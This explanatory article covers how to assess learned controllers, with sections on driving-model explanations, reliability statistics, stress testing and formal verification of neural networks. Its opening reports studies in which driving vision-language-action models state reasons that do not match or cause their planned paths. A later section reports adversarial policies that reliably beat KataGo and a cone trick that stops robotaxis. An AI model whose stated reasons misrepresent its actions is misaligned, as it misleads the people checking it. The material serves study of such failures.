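These comparisons involve separately trained models, so they don't show how a trained model's own text affects its driving. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this directly in four models. They kept the images fixed, edited the text the model had written and measured how far the planned path moved. To allow for models that react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. They expressed the result as a share of the movement caused by blanking the cameras. They also checked whether paths ended up on the side, left or right, named in the model's unedited text.

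| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of changing the stated decision | Path matched the stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | 7% | −1% | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

The direction AutoVLA stated nearly always matched the direction of its path, but rewriting the decision in its text changed the path less than deleting the text did. The text's content had more effect on the paths of Nvidia's two Alpamayo models, but the direction they stated predicted where the path ended no better than chance. An explanation can therefore match an action without causing it, and can also influence an action that it describes incorrectly.

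The figures for direction probably make the Alpamayo models look worse than they are. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the path ended on, but a car that moves slightly left on a road that bends right will still end up on the right. Yu and colleagues compared Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons with its paths by hand, taking the road into account. The path matched the stated reason in 74 of the 100 cases where that reason was sound.

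Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found an even sharper contrast between whether a model's words match its actions and whether they cause them. Near most hazards, ORION's words matched its actions best of the three models tested. But a text that had made ORION slow down had practically the same effect after the researchers shuffled its words into nonsense. Repeating the word "depicts" slowed the car almost twice as much as the original text.

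Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its text. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a warning about a car that wasn't there, it traveled 20 meters less in six seconds. In another test, it kept stopping on an empty suburban road while its text described imaginary speed bumps and animals, and it completed the route once they replaced the text with an instruction to accelerate. These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because the simulator's images were unlike the model's training images, which may have made it rely more on the text.

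Training can make a model's stated reasons more faithful, but training it to drive better doesn't necessarily do so. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes, one with extra reinforcement learning and one without. The extra training often improved the path even where the reasons stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model to keep its observations, reasons and actions consistent. It scored 4% higher than the best existing method on their measure of faithfulness and responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare changes in a scene. They acknowledge that a model can be perfectly consistent and still compute its path without using the text.

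### Do explanations help people find faults?

Saliency maps have done poorly when people had to use them to judge a model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) gave participants image classifiers with deliberate defects. The participants mostly failed to recognize the defective models from the maps and relied on the models' answers instead. However, the maps themselves could reveal one kind of fault, where a classifier had learned to recognize backgrounds instead of objects.

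In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether explanations help people understand a controller. They showed 124 non-experts a network playing a simple strategy game. Each person was given saliency maps, bar charts of the rewards the network expected from each action, both, or neither. Only those who saw both understood the network clearly better than those who saw neither. The participants were not trained operators, and the game was very different from control-room work.

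Readable policies have a better record of helping specialists find faults. Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that networks playing Pong learned to rely on the opponent's paddle, which normally moves with the ball. Such a network can score perfectly in ordinary play but fail when the opponent behaves differently.

Written reasons may help predict failures even when they are unfaithful, because a mismatch between the reason and the path is a warning sign. Yu and colleagues examined 150 decisions by the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes. In 50 of them, the stated reason was unsound, usually because it mentioned something that the images didn't support. Of the other 100 decisions, 26 had a path that didn't match the reason, and 7 of those paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching paths.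 The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these rates may not hold in ordinary driving, and their automatic checker often raised false alarms. Checking for mismatches also can't catch cases in which the reason and the path agree but are both wrong.

### What an accident investigator can use

After a crash, an investigator needs to know what caused one action, and re-running the decision often shows this better than an attribution score does. The first step is to reproduce the original action. Many newer models use random numbers to generate text and paths, so the car has to record its inputs and either the random numbers or the starting value that generates them. When Nguyen and colleagues fed models their own text again with the same random numbers, the planned path was identical in all 24 experiments. Re-runs in which a simulated car drove on for six seconds were less exact, with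 an average difference of 0.6 meters.

The investigator can then change one thing and run the decision again. Manalu and colleagues did this by removing objects from camera images. They discarded images in which the edit erased a car but left the red glow of its taillights, because the network might still react to the glow. In the scenes they kept, the models stopped mentioning the missing object, but the new path did not always match the new reason they gave. A saliency map or a written reason can suggest which object to remove first, and the re-run shows whether that object affected the decision.

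How much people can learn from the log depends on how the controller is built. The log of the Uber crash was informative because a separate part of the software labeled objects. A single network that turns images directly into a path may leave no record of such labels. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a component that detects pedestrians should also output its evidence, how uncertain it is and the conditions under which its answer is reliable, and that it should report "unknown" if the evidence is insufficient.

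## What can testing and operating experience establish?

Re-running a decision can show why a controller failed in a particular case, but not how often it will fail. The direct way to measure the failure rate is to run the controller and count its failures, which takes a very long time when failures are rare.

### Three divided by the rate

Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of r per hour, so that its chance of running for t hours without a failure is exp(−rt). Testers run it for t hours and see no failures. If the true rate were r or higher, the chance of such a clean run would be at most exp(−rt). Setting that chance to 5% gives

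exp(−rt) = 0.05, so rt = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and t ≈ 3/r

A run of 3/r hours without failure gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r per hour. For 99% confidence, the run has to last 4.6/r hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) includes the same figure in its tables. The same arithmetic works for a device that acts on demand. To show with 95% confidence that an emergency valve fails less than once in 1,000 demands, testers need about 3,000 successes in a row.

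Showing that an aircraft meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of nonstop flight by a single aircraft. Even a large fleet's record falls far short. The Airbus family that includes the Qantas flight 72 aircraft had flown 28 million hours with one known failure of that kind. With one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so this record gives 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than about once in 6 million hours.

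The test is also hard to pass. A controller whose true failure rate is exactly r has only a 5% chance of finishing it without a failure. That chance rises to 22% if the true rate is half of r, and to 74% if it is a tenth of r. A failure during the test therefore doesn't show that the controller misses its target.

### Why debugging and duplication don't help enough

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to flight software that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. They then examined two possible shortcuts.

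To build a reliability growth model, testers fix each fault as they find it, record how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target failure rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

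Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Later faults take longer to find, and removing them helps less. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives an example in which nearly 12 times as much testing increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. He also cites data on large IBM systems, where about a third of the faults would each show up only about once in 5,000 years of use.

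The other shortcut is N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote. Testers could use each version's failure rate to calculate how often most of them fail together, but only if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson showed that they don't, so testers would have to measure the joint failures directly, which saves no time.

A moderately long test can even mislead. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they really fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably still show no joint failures. The testers could easily conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability about a thousandfold.

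Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion in 1993 using Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as a matter of belief that evidence updates. If all rates seem equally plausible at first, then after t₀ hours without a failure

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A controller that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running another year without failing. To claim a one in a billion chance of failure in the next hour, one would need about a billion hours of operation without a failure.

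Both papers are about hand-written software, but their arithmetic doesn't depend on how the software was produced, so the same limit applies to learned controllers. But it also applies to the airliner code that regulators have approved for decades based on other evidence.

The limit is less severe for controllers that act rarely or have few possible inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their target would take about 1.3 years. For flight control, with ten decisions a second, it would take more than a million years. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain acts only on demand. It takes about 46,000 tests without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and Littlewood reports that engineers ran about that many.

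Testers can try every possible input to a controller only if the input is small enough. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, estimates that a 32-core computer could do this within a day for a control algorithm that reads three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no signals, which have about 134 million combinations. If the water tank from earlier had an 8-bit level sensor, its network would have only 256 possible inputs. An 8-bit greyscale camera image of 10 by 10 pixels has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values. Learned controllers are often used for tasks with large inputs.

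### Deaths per mile

Fatal road crashes are much more common than catastrophic aircraft failures, so testing for them is more realistic. The United States had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (*Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*), but a full year is a better baseline because the rate varies with the season.

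The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a death rate below 1.10.

| Deaths during the test | Number that replaces 3 in 3/r | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 572 million |
| 5 | 10.5 | 956 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.5 billion |

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by June 2026, almost exactly the distance required if no one had died. But at least two people died in crashes involving the cars in 2025, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe. In both crashes, someone else had run into the Waymo from behind. If those deaths count, as they should when the human rate also includes crashes regardless of fault, Waymo needs at least 572 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles through March, so its cars were driving about 50 million miles a quarter. At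 that pace they would need another year and a half, assuming no more deaths.

The national rate is an imperfect benchmark. It includes rural highways and freeways, while Waymo's published record covers city streets. It also counts deaths, not vehicles involved in fatal crashes. The IIHS study's estimate for human drivers on comparable streets was about one fatal crash per 50 million miles. With that benchmark and two fatal crashes, the required distance falls by nearly half, to roughly 315 million miles.

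These distances once seemed out of reach. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched the human death rate at the time. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires far more driving, because the fleet would have to record about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimated that this would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take Waymo about 44 years at 50 million miles a quarter.

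A fleet's operating record can establish more about common events than rare ones. With three serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles, Waymo's record gives 95% confidence that its crash rate is at least 86% below the human rate, if Waymo's estimate of the human rate is right. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach to automatic emergency brakes. Testers count how often a car brakes for no reason, instead of waiting for deaths, and require this to be rarer than human rear-end collisions. This is cautious because most needless braking doesn't cause a crash. However, a low rate of minor failures generally supports a claim about deaths only if the two have much the same causes.

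### What assessors already believe

The 3/r rule does not account for what people knew before the test. Bayesian methods can, but they normally require an assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which few people can do honestly. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues at City University London helped develop, requires the assessor to state only one belief. It then uses the least favorable probabilities consistent with that belief.

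Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any testing, that a car's death rate per mile is at most a tenth of r, the rate for human drivers.

1. Within that 90%, the method assumes a rate of exactly r/10. Any lower rate would make a clean record more likely and so count more strongly in the car's favor.
2. For the other 10%, it assumes a rate just above r. Such a car misses the target but is more likely than any worse car to have a clean record anyway.
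3. After t miles without a death, Bayes' rule gives the assessor's new confidence that the rate is no higher than r:

confidence = 0.9 × exp(−rt/10) / (0.9 × exp(−rt/10) + 0.1 × exp(−rt))

This reaches 95% when t is about 0.83/r, or 75 million miles instead of the 272 million required by the simple rule. But if the assessor was only 50% sure at the start, the car needs about 300 million miles, slightly more than under the simple rule. The 95% here is a degree of belief, whereas the 95% in the simple rule describes how reliable the test is. The saving depends on the initial 90%, which therefore needs evidence of its own. Even starting from 90%, the aviation target would require 830 million failure-free hours.

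At Sizewell B, evidence about the software came from its development process, automated analysis of the code and extensive testing. Littlewood reports that the experts agreed this supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, rather than the one in 10,000 that the plant had originally required. He also describes how a simple backup could support a stronger claim. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a one in 100 chance that the backup has any flaw at all, then

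chance that both fail ≤ 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

This assumes that whether the backup is flawed has nothing to do with when the main system fails. Littlewood finds that assumption more plausible than the assumption that two complicated programs fail independently. But the backup has to be simple enough for someone to believe that it might be perfect.

Prior evidence of this kind is harder to find for a learned controller. Reviewers can check written code against its design line by line, but a network's weights have no such design. Airliner software also resembles earlier software that has flown for decades, while the designs of driving networks change within a few years. A high score on held-out data is weaker evidence than it seems, because those data usually come from the same places and sensors as the training data. Littlewood warns that even for written software there is surprisingly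 little evidence about which development methods produce reliable programs, so this difference in prior evidence is one of degree.

The best prior evidence about a new version of a driving system is probably the record of the previous version, provided the two behave alike.

### Making rare events common

Most miles are uneventful, so testers can save time by concentrating on dangerous situations, usually in a simulator. One approach is to search for failures. In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm controls everything around the system, such as other aircraft and sensor errors, and learns which sequences of events lead to a collision, giving priority to likely ones. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues used this method in 2015 to look for near collisions in simulations of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

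If a search for failures finds one, it shows that the failure is possible and gives engineers something to fix, but it doesn't show how often the failure will happen. If the search finds nothing, the system may be safe or the search may have been poor.

Importance sampling can estimate the frequency of rare failures. Testers make dangerous events more common in the simulator, then correct for this in the calculation. If a pedestrian steps out right in front of the car in one scene in a million, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1% of those scenes, the true failure rate is one in 100 million scenes. Testers who simulate ordinary traffic would need 10 billion scenes to see about 100 failures.

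If they make a pedestrian step out in half of all scenes instead, they need only 20,000 scenes. About 10,000 of these contain the pedestrian, and the car fails in about 100. Each failure then counts for less than one, because the event is 500,000 times as common as in reality:

estimated rate = 100 × (0.000001 / 0.5) / 20,000 = 1 in 100 million

Feng and colleagues (2023) used a related method to test a real car on test tracks, with simulated traffic around it. An algorithm learned when the simulated vehicles should do something dangerous and when they should drive normally. The researchers reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

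The method depends on the figure of one in a million, which has to come from real traffic. If pedestrians step out five times as often, the estimated failure rate will be a fifth of the true rate. The estimate also omits any danger that nobody put in the simulator. If the car fails when it sees a pedestrian's reflection in a shop window, and the simulator has no reflections, the estimate will leave out those failures however many scenes the testers run.

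Simulators can also model the physics or the other road users inaccurately. The racing drone's neural network finished every run in simulation but only 85% of its real flights. Changing how the other cars behaved in the nuPlan benchmark put a learned planner ahead of a rule-based one. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an American research workshop, lists weak relevance to real conditions and a lack of good coverage measures among the limits of testing and simulation. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing test driving and concluded that none could fully replace it.

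### When the record stops applying

All of these calculations use past failures to predict future ones, so they depend on the controller and its operating conditions staying much the same, but self-driving car companies change both.

Littlewood recommends treating a safety-critical program as new after each fix and counting only its failure-free operation since then. The fix may have introduced a fault worse than the one it removed, and data from before the fix can't rule this out. Applying this rule strictly to a driverless fleet would discard most of its mileage. Suppose each version of Waymo's software stayed in use for three months and drove 50 million miles. If it crashed at the same rates as human drivers, each version would be in about ten serious-injury crashes and about one fatal crash. Three months would be long enough to notice that a new version was no safer than human drivers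 overall, but far too short to learn much about deaths.

Miles driven with an earlier version of a vehicle's software count toward the new version only if engineers have reason to think that the update did not change how the vehicle drives, or improved it. An update that changes only a back-seat screen, for example, is no reason to discard the earlier mileage. Engineers can run the new version on recordings of past failures to check whether those failures recur, but this tells them little about new ones. Retraining a network can change its behavior in unrelated situations, as can adding a rule to a large rule base, though programmers can often limit such changes in a written program by keeping its parts separate.

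Fixing a system after incidents may prove little about its reliability, as Waymo's freeway service shows. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that incidents in May 2026 led to a restriction and corrective changes, and that Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. Six days later the state barred its driverless cars from freeways, citing both the closure incident and a car that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. The researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from Waymo's past miles.

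None of these freeway incidents would appear in a crash rate. Ladkin and Littlewood say the statistics are valid only if people detect every failure, and a company that counts only crashes will miss the car that entered a closed lane and left it without crashing.

A move to a new place has a similar effect. If a fleet has driven 300 million miles, including only 30,000 in snow without a crash, we can be 95% confident only that it crashes less than once per 10,000 miles in snow. New cities also start with little data. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which Waymo reports as 100% fewer than human drivers. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, so a fleet no better than them would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

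Written software also depends on its surroundings. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as past ones, and they give an example of why a close match may not be enough. Some industrial programs have a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs turns on. A customer may not know about this mode, and the service record won't include it. If the customer's own equipment occasionally produces that combination, the program will stop performing its normal function. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

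Taken literally, their condition would make every driving record useless, since no two weeks of traffic are identical. It is more practical to ask which differences could matter and collect enough data on each. However, the hidden maintenance mode shows that people may overlook differences that matter.

### Superhuman players with a blind spot

A controller can have an excellent average record and still fail almost every time in one unusual kind of situation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), gives a clear example from the board game Go. KataGo, a program that learned by playing millions of games against itself, plays better than any human. The researchers kept its network fixed and trained a second network, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo had enough search time to play at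 a superhuman level.

The adversary doesn't play Go well in general. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't seem to detect the danger until it is too late to save its stones. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without help from a computer.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defenses. The first trained KataGo on examples of such positions, as its developers had already begun to do. The second alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, for nine rounds. The third was a Go program built on a different kind of network. Some of the defenses stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won more than three quarters of their games against each defended program. Most of these attackers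 used new versions of the ring trick.

Testing is easier in Go than in driving because the rules are exact, the simulator is perfect and everybody agrees who won. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was genuine, but that record did not predict these losses because the adversary steered games into positions that hardly ever arise in ordinary play.

The same thing can happen to a controller that moves a body. In 2020 Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against simulated humanoid robots that had learned to play simple sports. One opponent, a goalkeeper, learned to win by falling over and lying in an odd position, which somehow disrupted the kicker's movements. The kicker did far better when the researchers hid the goalkeeper from it.

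A failure that needs a very strange scene may add almost nothing to the crash rate if that scene arises only by chance. It matters more when people look for weaknesses, as they sometimes do. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco discovered that they could stop a driverless taxi by placing a traffic cone on its hood. This almost never happens by accident, so millions of miles of ordinary driving would not have shown how often it would happen once people knew the trick.

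Rule-based code can also have blind spots of this kind. Hackers exploit inputs that programmers never expected, and the Qantas aircraft dived because two false readings came 1.2 seconds apart, exactly the interval needed to defeat a written check. But investigators could find that check, see why the interval mattered and describe the precise pattern that caused the failure. Tseng and colleagues could describe KataGo's weakness only by its results on the board, and training against examples of it did not remove it.

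## What can mathematical proof establish about a learned controller?

Testing can miss a weakness like KataGo's because testers try only some of the possible situations. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody thought to test. Such proofs are possible for neural networks because a network is a formula, even if a very long one. The water tank network from earlier is small enough to verify by hand.

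### Bounding the tank's network

The network sets the valve opening to

u = ReLU(e + 1) − ReLU(e)

where e is the target level minus the actual level. Suppose we want to prove that u stays between 0 and 1 whenever the water is within one unit of the target, so that e lies between −1 and 1. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value that each step of the calculation could produce.

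1. e + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so ReLU(e + 1) does too.
2. ReLU(e) lies between 0 and 1.
3. The difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but useless, since a valve can't be 200% open. The problem arises in the last step, where a result of −1 would need e to be −1 in the first term and 1 in the second at the same time. The method treats each appearance of a variable as a separate variable, which *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) calls the dependency problem.

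The remedy is to split the range at e = 0, where the second neuron switches on, and to keep formulas instead of numbers.

- For e between −1 and 0, the second term is zero and u = e + 1, which runs from 0 to 1.
- For e between 0 and 1, u = (e + 1) − e = 1.

Together these give the true range, 0 to 1. Splitting alone would not give this range, because interval arithmetic on the upper half still gives 0 to 2.

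### How a verifier handles larger networks

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading tool automates both steps. Over a given range, some neurons always output zero and others always pass their input through unchanged, so the tool can replace them with exact formulas. A neuron that might switch is harder. If its input x runs from a negative number l to a positive number h, the tool traps its output between two straight lines:

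a × x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ h × (x − l) / (h − l)

Here a can be any number from 0 to 1. The tool starts at the network's output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with whichever line gives a safe bound, until it has one linear formula that is never above the output and another that is never below it. The extreme values of a linear formula over a box of inputs are easy to calculate. This procedure is called bound propagation, and one pass takes about as long as the backward pass used in training.

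In the tank example, only the second neuron might switch. The upper bound on the valve opening is (e + 1) − a × e. This bound reaches 2 when the slope a is 0, but setting a to 1 makes it equal 1 everywhere, which is the exact answer and needs no split. The "alpha" in the tool's name refers to these slopes, which the tool adjusts to tighten the bounds. The "beta" part adds the conditions of a split, such as "this neuron is on," to the bound calculation.

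When the bounds are still too loose, the tool branches by cutting an input's range in half or treating a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately, then bounds each piece. It discards the pieces that pass and splits the rest again, handling tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor. It also searches for counterexamples, which are inputs that break the specification. It reports "verified," "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown."

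The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If n neurons can each be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is 4 for the tank but about 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 neurons. Dividing the input ranges instead has a similar problem. Splitting each range into ten gives 100,000 boxes for 5 inputs and a trillion for 12. Good bounds usually eliminate most of the pieces or boxes at once, but no known method is fast on every network.

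There is probably no fast general method for verifying ReLU networks, because the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody has found a fast general solution. One set of test problems for verifiers turns logic puzzles into small ReLU networks, so that proving a property of the network amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

### Closing the loop

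A bound on the valve opening doesn't show that the tank won't overflow. For that, the proof has to include the plant. Suppose a fully open valve adds 0.5 units of water per time step and users draw off 0.3:

next e = e − 0.5 × u + 0.3

The same split works here.

- For e between −1 and 0, u = e + 1, so next e = 0.5 × e − 0.2, which lies between −0.7 and −0.2.
- For e between 0 and 1, u = 1, so next e = e − 0.2, which lies between −0.2 and 0.8.

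A level anywhere between −1 and 1 therefore moves to somewhere between −0.7 and 0.8 at the next step, which is inside the original range. The same argument applies to every later step, so two lines of algebra prove that a level starting anywhere between −1 and 1 stays in that range for all time. A range that the closed loop never leaves once inside is called an invariant set.

This proof depends on the connection between e and u. If we knew only that u lies between 0 and 1, we would calculate that the next e could be as low as −1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −1.2 or as high as 1 − 0 + 0.3 = 1.3, which doesn't prove that e stays between −1 and 1. The calculation includes cases that this controller never produces, such as a shut valve when the water is a whole unit too low. Repeating it for ten steps widens the range to between −3 and 4, although e never leaves the range from −1 to 1 in the modeled tank.

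For plants with no obvious invariant set, engineers often use reachability analysis, which calculates, step by step, a set guaranteed to contain every state the plant could be in. If this set never contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered. But small overestimates can accumulate at each step, as they did in the tank, until the set is too large to prove the system safe.

The tank's proof also assumes an outflow of 0.3 units per step. If users start drawing 0.6 units per step, the valve is fully open once the water is below the target, but the shortfall still grows by 0.1 at every step (next e = e − 0.5 + 0.6 = e + 0.1). Even if the water starts one unit above the target, it is below the target after three steps and outside the proven range after thirteen. The algebra is still correct and the controller has not changed, but the proof does not cover this outflow.

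An engineer could have proved more by allowing for different outflows. The range from −1 to 1 is invariant for any outflow between 0 and 0.5, even one that changes at every step. Above 0.5, users draw more water than the open valve can supply, so no controller could maintain the water level.

### Certificates

Invariant sets for more complicated plants are rarely simple boxes, so engineers look for a certificate, a function of the plant's state whose values prove that the plant behaves as required.

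A Lyapunov function, V, proves that a plant settles at a resting state. For a plant that moves in steps, it has to meet two conditions:

- V is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else.
- V is lower at the next state than at the current one, except at the resting state.

With an outflow of 0.3, the tank rests at e = −0.4, where the valve is 60% open. The distance from that point, V = |e + 0.4|, is a Lyapunov function on the range from −1 to 1, because each step halves it when e is below 0 and reduces it by 0.2 when e is above 0.

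A barrier function, B, proves that a plant stays out of danger, whether or not it settles. It has to meet three conditions:

- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B never goes from zero or negative to positive in one step.

If the water starts within one unit of the target and the rim is 1.5 units above it, B = |e| − 1 meets all three conditions. The invariant set proves the last one. (Engineers can also enforce a barrier condition while the plant is running, by overriding actions that would break it.)

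People can rarely guess a suitable function for a drone or a walking robot, so they train a neural network to represent it. One common method alternates between a learner and a verifier.

1. The learner adjusts the certificate, and often the controller too, until the conditions hold at a sample of states.
2. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole region.
3. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, the learner adds it to the sample and trains again.
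4. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid.

Nobody has to trust the learner, because an invalid certificate fails the check. However, the search for a certificate may never finish, and failing to find one doesn't show that the controller is unsafe.

The details of the check affect what it proves. V stops falling at the resting state, so tools allow a small tolerance there and prove slightly less about nearby states. Alpha-beta-CROWN works on boxes, but a Lyapunov function normally proves stability only where V is below some limit, so requiring V to fall throughout the box would often reject a valid certificate. Li and colleagues recommend proving instead that, at every state in the box, V either falls or is above the limit.

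Harapanahalli and colleagues included the verifier's bounds in training, so that training favors controllers that are easy to verify. For a simulated drone with ten state variables, they trained a controller and a certificate in less than ten minutes. The certificate proves that flight paths within a region move closer together, but it does not by itself prove that the drone stays in that region.

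Whether a proof succeeds can depend on how a formula is written. In one example, two expressions are always equal, but bound propagation gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5 for the first and −5 to 0 for the second. The proof must show that the value is never positive, so only the second expression works.

### From days to seconds

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had trained 45 small neural networks to replace the system's large table of advice. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

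In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a tool they used to check ten properties of these networks. One was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities, and treats a neuron's on and off states as separate cases only when necessary. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some did not finish.

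Researchers now use 186 of these checks as a standard test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Each failure comes with a specific input that an engineer can examine.

Alpha-beta-CROWN won the competition. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases (94%) in the main track, and the table shows its results for some of those cases.

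| What the network does | Inputs | Property holds | Property fails | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Lyapunov check for a simple drone model | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Object detection (simplified YOLO) | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image recognition (small vision transformers) | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

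Some of this progress comes from better branching. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), the winning team describes a method that discards parts of a region it has already settled. The method can cut the time needed to verify neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled every case for VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but left over a third unsettled for the vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000. The difficulty also depends on the property being verified. In the image cases, this is typically that a network gives the same answer for all images very close to a given image. For the vision transformers, "very close" means that no color value changes by more than 1 part in 255. In another set of cases,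 the property is that a network still recognizes an object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimeter.

Networks can be trained to make such proofs easier, but this lowers their accuracy. On one set of small images, a network trained this way was right on 84% of them and provably stable on 66% when color values could change by up to 2 parts in 255. Another network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 parts in 255, was right on 57% and provably stable on 35%.

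### Closed loops are still small

Proofs that include the plant are less advanced than proofs about the controller alone. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 simulated plants with neural network controllers. The controllers have at most about 1,000 neurons, and the plants have at most 12 state variables.

| Plant | State variables | What the tools had to prove | Result |
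|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | The gap stays safe for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows down | All four tools proved it |
| Drone | 12 | It reaches the right altitude within 5 seconds | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Airplane | 12 | Its sideways position and angles stay within limits for 2 seconds | Three tools found a violation |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | It is upright and centered from 8 to 10 seconds | One tool proved it, for a smaller range of starting states |
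| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Its speed stays below a limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | Not settled |

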